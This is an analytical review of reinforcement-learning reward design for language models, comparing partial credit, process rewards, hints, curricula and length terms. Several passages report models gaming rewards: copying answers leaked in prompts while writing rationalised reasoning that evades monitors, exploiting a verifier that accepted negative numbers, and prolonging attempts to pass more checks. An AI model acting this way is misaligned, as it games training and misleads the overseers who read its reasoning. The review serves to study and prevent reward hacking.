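There is less experimental evidence on partial credit than on step scores. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used programming tasks with a deliberate loophole and found no significant difference in hacking between credit for each test passed and all-or-nothing credit. Using easier problems cut the share of training runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. The loophole was available under both rewards, so the comparison provides little evidence about exploits that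 only partial credit makes possible.

A model can easily earn format rewards without solving anything, as in Amani and colleagues' puzzle. But a format reward stops influencing training once the model always earns it, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. A step score or a length term can affect training for much longer, since the model can usually still raise its score a little.

Making a shaping term small doesn't limit the danger of reward hacking in a group where every attempt fails, if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts fail and one of them gets a bonus of 0.01. The division gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. Without the division, its advantage is only about 0.009.

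### Defences that tie the extra reward to success

The most direct defence of dense rewards is to pay them only for correct answers. *H²R* (2026) uses hints to score a model's working, and calculates the reward as

0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, s/4)

for a correct answer with a process score of s, and 0 for a wrong answer. The paper compares this rule with two looser ones on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| When the process score counts | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a process score of at least 3 |
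|---|---|---|
| Only for correct answers | 45.7% | 0% |
| Partly for wrong answers too | 41.3% | 18.7% |
| For all answers | 39.1% | 34.2% |

The paper treats the last column as the rate of reward hacking. If that column counts only answers that were rewarded for their process score, the 0% is true by definition. The unrounded accuracies also match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the differences may amount to only two or three problems. But the direction is expected, because the looser rules reward plausible working that leads to a wrong answer.

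Under the strict rule, however, a group in which every attempt fails still produces no update. The rule can help a model choose between correct solutions but not find the first one. The same is true of any method that rewards the process only after success. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a programming example, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on the results of running the code.

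*VeriGate* is designed to keep a training signal when all attempts at a problem get the same outcome reward. It uses the outcome verifier to control step-level training instead of replacing the outcome reward with a process score. The paper presents evidence that this resists hacking, but on the hard problems used for that test, the outcome reward stayed close to zero with ordinary GRPO, with the process score as the reward, and with VeriGate. The method may have avoided the harm caused by step scores there, but it did not teach the model to solve the problems.

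Rahman and colleagues report the best result for a process reward model. Their most successful judge explains its verdict on each step before it accepts or rejects the whole solution, and training uses only that final verdict. The trained model averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with an outcome reward based on reference answers and 44.1% for one trained with a judge that gave step verdicts without explanations.

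This is good evidence that a learned judge can be useful, which weakens the case for avoiding such judges altogether. It doesn't show that dense rewards are safe, because the gain again came from a pass/fail reward.

### A new gap without a new reward

A hint can create a new way to earn reward without serving the purpose of training, even though it leaves the reward unchanged. The model may learn a shortcut that works only with the hint, and this shortcut earns reward even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

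The simplest such shortcut is copying an answer that the hint reveals. A long prefix may contain the final answer or leave only a line of arithmetic to do, and selected steps can also reveal the answer, as in PieceHint's farm-animal puzzle.

A hint can also help without stating the answer. If it narrows the answer to a whole number from 10 to 20, a model that guesses at random is right once in 11 attempts on average. A group of eight guesses then has a 53% chance of containing at least one correct answer.

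Models can also reach correct answers through shortcuts when there are no hints. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judged that 8.2–44.1% of leading models' correct answers, depending on the model, came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The overall share of solutions with shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on HLE, a collection of expert-level questions. If the same pattern holds in training, correct answers are the weakest evidence of sound reasoning on the hard problems that developers use hints for.

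These figures depend on a strict idea of what counts as a shortcut. In one example, a model must find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimates their size from the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. The automatic judge used to produce the figures also agreed with human experts in only about 75% of cases. It found 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified, which is why Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. They tested finished models, so they didn't measure how often training rewards shortcuts.

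Developers try to keep hints from giving away the solution. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hint writer's instructions are to offer three levels of help, never reveal the final answer, and avoid simply providing steps to copy. HiLL's rule against leaks covers key calculations as well as the final answer.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check whether such rules work, using multiple-choice questions about images. A separate model sees the answer options and the hint, but neither the image nor the question. If the hint helps it choose the right option, the hint must be leaking information about the answer. In the paper's tests, the hints never helped significantly, and a manual check of 100 hints found no leaks. These hints were for models in use, not in training, but a developer could test training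 hints the same way. The check can't catch a hint that reveals the answer only when combined with the question, as the last steps of a solution often do.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Wang and colleagues tested how a model behaves when copying always works. They put the correct answer at the start of each mathematics problem, disguised as a problem ID, and trained the model with a pass/fail reward for the final answer. The prompt did not explain what the number was.

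The trained model learned to copy the number, and it failed when Wang and colleagues removed the number or replaced it with a wrong one. Yet its written reasoning still looked like an attempt to solve the problem. In one example, it had to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf, and the answer was 48. It arrived at the product 2! · 2! · 3! · 4, which is 96, but gave the result as 48. The model had adjusted its calculation to fit an answer it already had, which researchers call rationalisation.

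This is hard to catch with a monitor, another language model that reads the reasoning and looks for signs of cheating. Wang and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter monitor with their own method, TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model can already give the rewarded answer near the start, it probably didn't need the rest of the reasoning. They measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that were correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one mathematics test with three-billion-parameter models, TRACE came close to 1 and the monitor levelled off around 0.7.

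In the programming version, the prompt openly included a solution, along with instructions not to cheat and to admit any cheating. TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1 because the model afterwards gave a reasonable-looking justification for the code.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much calculation the hint required. For example, one hint gave 3 × 3 + 3 instead of the answer, 12. The more calculation a hint required, the longer the model took to learn to use it, but the reward ended up close to the maximum in every version. The large monitor caught cheating with the hints that required the most work, because the model had to write the calculation down. It missed cheating when the prompt stated the answer directly, since copying leaves no trace in the reasoning.

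All of these were planted loopholes that gave away the complete answer, stayed in the prompts throughout training and had no instructional content. A typical teaching hint contains only part of a solution, and the developer often shortens it over time or mixes in problems without hints. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary hints cause cheating. It does show what can happen if a hint leaks the answer, and the loopholes that required a short calculation resemble a solution prefix that stops just before the end.

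Mixing in problems without hints may not be enough to prevent this. In another test, only about a quarter of the problems came with the answer, and the model still learned to use it where it was available.

### Which failures testing reveals

A model that has only learned to copy from hints will do badly without them. Developers normally test without hints, so the model's benchmark score won't improve. Training with hints wastes computing time in this case, but it doesn't mislead developers into thinking the model has improved.

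A model that learns to exploit a reward term can keep the habit when deployed. Wang and colleagues give an example with a second loophole, a verifier that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The model kept its reasoning and put a minus sign in front of the result. The loophole was in the verifier rather than a shaping term, but the habit is similar to padding a solution with unnecessary steps. The habit doesn't depend on anything in the prompt, so closing the loophole after training would not remove it. A test of final answers won't reveal a habit that affects only the style or length of a response.

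The difference in visibility is real but not absolute, because a developer who tracks the outcome reward separately from the shaping term can see one rise without the other. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence with their small judge.

Conversely, a test without hints misses a model that reasons normally on its own but adopts any answer it finds in the prompt. Such a model could do well on benchmarks and still accept a user's wrong suggestion, then write a convincing justification for it. To detect this behavior, a developer has to include a wrong hint, as Wang and colleagues did, and see whether the model follows it.

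### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the same hard problems, once with hints and once with dense rewards, and measured reward hacking in both cases.

*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. Fu trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model in eleven different ways on 20,830 visual mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of these problems per attempt. In the run that used only hints, 95% of rollouts at first began with part of a reference solution, but none did in the last 200 of the 500 training steps. The resulting model solved 51.4% of 800 new problems of the same kind, compared with 41.0% after ordinary GRPO.

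Fu then looked for signs that the hint-trained models had cheated:

| Possible explanation for the gain | Result |
|---|---|
| Guessing common answers | Accuracy was 48.9%, and guessing could explain at most 8.7% |
| Exploiting the format reward | Correct responses contained several steps of reasoning, with a median of 270 characters |
| Test problems built from the same templates as training problems | This explained about 3 points of the accuracy |

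The result for guessing is convincing, but the result for format is less so, because Wang and colleagues' models also wrote several steps of reasoning when they copied the answer. Stronger evidence against copying is that the last 200 training steps used no hints and that the model also improved on a separate benchmark, where it scored 31.2%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary GRPO. Fu used only one training run per method.

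Some of the other ten methods also gave the model denser feedback, either from a larger model that rated every token or from a network that estimated the expected reward. None of them rewarded individual steps or partial results, and only the models trained with hints were tested for reward hacking. The study therefore suggests that hints can be used without much reward hacking, but it can't show that they cause less of it than dense rewards do.

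A direct comparison could train two copies of a model with the same reference solutions, giving one copy the opening steps as hints and using the solutions to score the other copy's steps. Such scoring is feasible, since *H²R* already turns hints into a reward. Researchers would need a stricter check that neither copy had trained against, such as human review of rewarded solutions. They would also need to compare the copies at similar success rates, because a model that solves fewer problems has more to gain from cheating.

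## Whether shaping terms are still needed

Developers usually add partial credit because a pass/fail reward gives a model nothing to learn from until its first success. Hints, easier problems and expert solutions can often produce that first success, and large developers have begun to use them. Baidu, for example, used hints in ERNIE 5.0. An outcome reward combined with these methods might therefore be enough, but this evidence does not establish that.

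Little evidence shows that any problem strictly requires partial credit, although it is sometimes the easiest remedy. But developers also use shaping terms for other purposes, such as limiting answer length, and the alternatives do not serve those purposes.

### From no successes to nearly all

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for partial credit. Sun and colleagues built programming problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours. The factory can remove the colour at the front and route the robot by that colour, or add a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text format for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions before.

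In the family they studied most closely, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 of them, with 768 rollouts per step. The reward was either pass/fail, which required a program to pass every test, or the share of tests it passed:

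| Training | Result on the target family |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail from the start | No progress |
| Partial credit throughout | Stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Partial credit for about 100 steps, then pass/fail | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |
| Basic puzzles, then pattern matching, then the target | Nearly complete success |
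| Basic puzzles, then reading numbers, then the target | Low success |

Partial credit helped the model start learning but didn't lead it to a full solution. A factory that rejects every robot gives the correct result for every tape that lacks the sequence, so a model can earn some credit without checking for the sequence. This may be why partial credit soon stopped helping.

The warm-up seems to have worked by making success rare instead of practically impossible. At a success rate of 0.01%, 768 rollouts per step produce a correct one about every 13 steps, or about 35 in 450 steps. Having to learn from so few successes could explain the long plateau. All the runs used the same random seed, and the timing of rare successes is partly luck, so 450 steps is only a rough guide to how long the plateau lasts. However, Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second model, which had 14 billion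 parameters.

On an easier family, where the model already had a low but positive success rate, it learned faster and more steadily with a warm-up of 100 steps of partial credit than with pass/fail rewards from the start. With partial credit on a harder family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle. Partial credit, like the other remedies, can therefore fail to produce a first success.

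### Easier puzzles as a substitute

The last two rows of the table compare partial credit with a curriculum. The two intermediate families were about equally hard. In one, the model had to design factories that recognise a repeating pattern of colours, which is close to finding a given sequence. In the other, the tape represented a binary number, and the factory had to check, for example, whether it was at least 27. Only the pattern puzzles prepared the model for the target family.

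So partial credit wasn't necessary even here, assuming the curriculum used the pass/fail reward, the default in these experiments. But the developer had to find a family that required the right skill, and couldn't have identified it by difficulty alone. Partial credit needed only the tests that the puzzles already had. In Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search experiments, by contrast, dense rewards failed and easier graphs worked. Sun and colleagues didn't test hints or expert solutions, which might also have worked.

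Two experiments tested ways to shorten the plateau after the warm-up without changing the reward. The first stored successful rollouts and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level, probably because the stored rollouts came from older versions of the model. Storing successes also helps only after the first success, so it can't replace the warm-up. The second experiment showed the model a test it had failed and let it continue its attempt. The rise again came earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution.

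### Ordinary programming problems

Partial credit brought no lasting benefit in the experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from two standard programming collections, once with a pass/fail reward and once with the share of tests passed. Apart from the reward, the settings were identical. The table gives average scores on 403 new problems:

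| Model and algorithm | pass@1, pass/fail | pass@1, partial credit | pass@16, pass/fail | pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first when trained with partial credit, but the pass/fail run caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because RLOO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn small differences between partial scores into large advantages when successes are scarce.

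In all four comparisons, pass@16 ended about two points lower with partial credit than without it. If partial credit had helped the models solve additional hard problems, pass@16 should have risen.

The training problems provide a more direct test. The DeepSeek model solved 2,650 of them at least once with each reward and 774 with neither. Only one run solved each of the other 97, and the split was nearly even, at 52 and 45. Two runs with the same reward would probably also differ on some problems, so these results show no sign that partial credit made a new set of problems solvable.

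Li and colleagues also tested a warm-up like the one that worked on the factory puzzles. They gave partial credit for the first 256 of 768 updates and then switched to pass/fail. The DeepSeek model reached 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, about the same as with pass/fail throughout.

The results most likely differ because the factory puzzles all belong to one family. A method that solves one of them solves the others, so a few lucky successes can improve the model on all 742. Each puzzle also came up about 36 times in 550 steps, whereas each problem in the programming collections came up about 14 times in the whole run. Those collections contain many unrelated problems, and solving one may do little to help with another. The models could also solve most of them already, so they often earned the pass/fail reward. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should track the never-solved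 problems separately, because an average over a mixed collection hides them.

### When passing more tests isn't progress

Li and colleagues also examined why partial credit helped so little. They took 392 problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed early in training and for which DeepSeek-R1 could supply a correct program. They made one small update based on partial credit and found that the probability of the correct program hardly changed.

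Adding a rewritten version of the correct program to the group made the original noticeably more likely. This is unsurprising, since the two programs were nearly the same, but it shows that a single success can be much more useful than a ranking of failures if the developer has a correct solution to add.

DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed programs into those that needed only a small repair and those that took a wrong approach, such as an unsuitable algorithm or code tailored to the tests. One problem asked for a grid in which each number is replaced by the product of all the others. One program multiplied all the numbers and then divided by each in turn, passing 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to the right method but scored lower because of a logical error, so the update favoured the slow approach.

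On 57.4% of the problems, partial credit encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach and discouraged at least one that was nearly right. This figure makes partial credit look worse than it is, because one such pair among 16 rollouts is enough to count. A fairer comparison takes the 318 problems with both kinds of failure and compares the best-scoring program of each kind. The program with the wrong approach scored higher on 36.5% of them. The number of tests passed therefore gives some information about progress, but it is unreliable.

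### A result in favour of partial credit

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for partial credit in *RefineRL*. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 to write programs for competition problems and to correct its own earlier attempts. Their preferred reward is the square of the share of tests, run in order, that a program passes before its first failure. A program that passes the first five of ten tests and fails the sixth scores 0.25, while one that fails only the last scores 0.81. Squaring makes the early tests worth less, which is meant to discourage programs that handle only easy cases.

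They compared three rewards on the same training data and tested the models on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Pass/fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The gap between pass/fail and squared credit is about six points, or ten to eleven problems in each set. That is larger than any difference Li and colleagues found.

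The pass/fail run barely improved on the untrained model, so it may still have been in the early phase, when partial credit was also ahead in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The training data may also have been harder for the model, because it included problems the model had just failed, shown together with the failed program. The pass/fail reward produces fewer useful groups on such problems. A longer pass/fail run would help show whether the advantage of partial credit lasts or is only an early lead, though even an early lead is valuable to a developer who can only do a short run.

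### Long tasks and expensive attempts

Partial credit looks most attractive when each attempt takes a lot of computing. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model at Tencent to carry out long tasks on a Linux command line. One task is to find which of hundreds of code changes caused a fault, fix the fault and prove that the fix works. An attempt can take more than 300 turns, and one batch of attempts uses hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments, so sampling each task a few hundred times until one attempt succeeds is hardly practical.

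Each task has a list of checks, with a median of four and a maximum of about 35. The reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20. Yang and colleagues used the number of checks passed instead of the share because harder tasks have more checks, and they wanted progress on those tasks to count for more. A complete solution to a task with four checks therefore earns 0.2, while passing half the checks on a task with 20 earns 0.5. The last check, which completes the task, earns the same 0.05 as any other.

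On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the model scored 49.4% after fine-tuning and 64.0% after 110 steps of reinforcement learning with this reward. The 64.0% is the highest score among several checkpoints tested on the same benchmark, so it is probably somewhat too high. An earlier run with a pass/fail reward never got above 47.2%.

The two runs aren't a fair test of the reward. The pass/fail run started from a model that scored only 43.8%, because it hadn't had the same fine-tuning. The run also used a different set of tasks and began with an untrained critic, the network that estimates how much reward to expect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no run that isolates the effect of the reward.

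Other results also make it hard to attribute the gains to the reward alone. When Yang and colleagues used GRPO with the same tasks and partial credit, the reward showed no upward trend, and the model scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps. With PPO and a trained critic, it reached 56.2% after 10 steps. The gains were also concentrated on tasks of medium difficulty, where the score rose from 58% to 78%, compared with a rise from 30% to 33% on the hardest tasks.

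The way the system collected attempts may have contributed to this. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, it started more than it needed and cancelled those that hadn't finished when the batch was full. In one step, it cancelled 48 of 561. Long attempts are more likely to come from hard tasks, and partial credit can't help if the system cancels an attempt before running the checks.

The reward also had the familiar side effect of lengthening the agent's attempts. In experiments with a smaller model, the agent kept prolonging them to pass more checks. In the main run, the average number of turns doubled during training and then levelled off. On the benchmark, the trained agent took 94 turns per task, three times as many as before reinforcement learning. Before training, Yang and colleagues had removed tasks with weak checks or obvious shortcuts, a sensible precaution because models readily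 exploit dense rewards.

These tasks may not have needed partial credit. Every task had a reference solution, so a developer could have run its first commands and let the agent continue from there, just as a model can be given the start of a solution to a mathematics problem. Training could also have started with easier versions of the hard tasks, because the developers had created harder tasks by extending the solutions of simpler ones. Yang and colleagues tried neither approach and mixed all the difficulties at random.

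### Terms that serve another purpose

An outcome reward gives a short correct solution and a very long one the same score. Developers may still prefer the short one, because long answers take more compute to generate and can run into the token limit. In *DAPO*, adding a length penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38% to 41%, though this compares single runs. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, uses almost the same penalty.

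Such a penalty should apply only above a set length, because otherwise it would teach the model to leave out too much. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) combines rewards for accuracy, format and length to train a model that reasons about videos. An answer within a set budget gets the full length reward, and only longer answers lose some of it. DAPO's penalty also doesn't apply to shorter answers.

The size of the shaping terms also matters. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents with a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure, a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions, and a length penalty that grows to at most 1. A long success still earns far more than a short failure. But when every attempt fails, even these small penalties can determine the whole update.

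DeepSeek's format and language rewards also have purposes that solving more problems wouldn't achieve. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because its base model was trained on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The final answers could still be correct, so the outcome reward didn't discourage this. A hint or an easier problem wouldn't have helped either. DeepSeek used thousands of more readable examples together with the language reward. That reward slightly reduces performance, which is acceptable if readable reasoning is a goal in itself.

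A developer can sometimes replace a shaping term with a stricter verifier, for example one that fails every answer in the wrong format. But this makes the first success rarer, because the model must get both the answer and the format right. Fine-tuning on a few well-formatted examples first would reduce that problem.

Some developers don't need shaping terms. Yang and colleagues turned off length shaping in their main run after a length penalty in earlier experiments failed to stop attempts from growing past 50 turns.

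### Choosing a remedy

Each alternative depends on something the developer may not have, such as a solution, easier problems that require the same skill, or attempts that take little compute.

Partial credit requires a verifier that can score parts of a result. Yang and colleagues couldn't have used it in their pass/fail run, because the checks in that task collection reported only an overall result. Mathematics problems with a single final answer have the same limitation, unless the developer adds a model to score the steps.

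The table suggests a first remedy to try in each situation.

| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves the problem about once in 100 attempts, and attempts are cheap | More rollouts on that problem | Verifier errors may outnumber true successes |
| The model never solves it, and a stronger model has written full solutions | Fine-tuning on those solutions before reinforcement learning | The solutions may contain shortcuts or cheating |
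| Only short human solutions exist | A short prefix as a hint, mixed with prompts that have no hint | The hint may give away the answer |
| No solution exists, but easier problems require the same skill | Training on a mixture with small steps in difficulty | Unrelated easy problems can slow learning on hard ones |
| No solution or suitable easier problem exists, but the verifier has many separate checks | A short warm-up with partial credit, then pass/fail | The model may stall or learn a wrong approach |
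| Attempts are very long and expensive | Starting partway through a reference solution if there is one, otherwise partial credit with a trained critic | Neither has had a controlled test on such tasks |
| The problem is impossible or its reference answer is wrong | Correcting or removing it | Removing solvable problems by mistake |
| Answers are correct but too long, unreadable or badly formatted | A small extra term, left out of groups in which every attempt fails | Accuracy may fall slightly |
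| None of the required inputs exists | Setting the problem aside and trying again later | The model may never learn to solve it |
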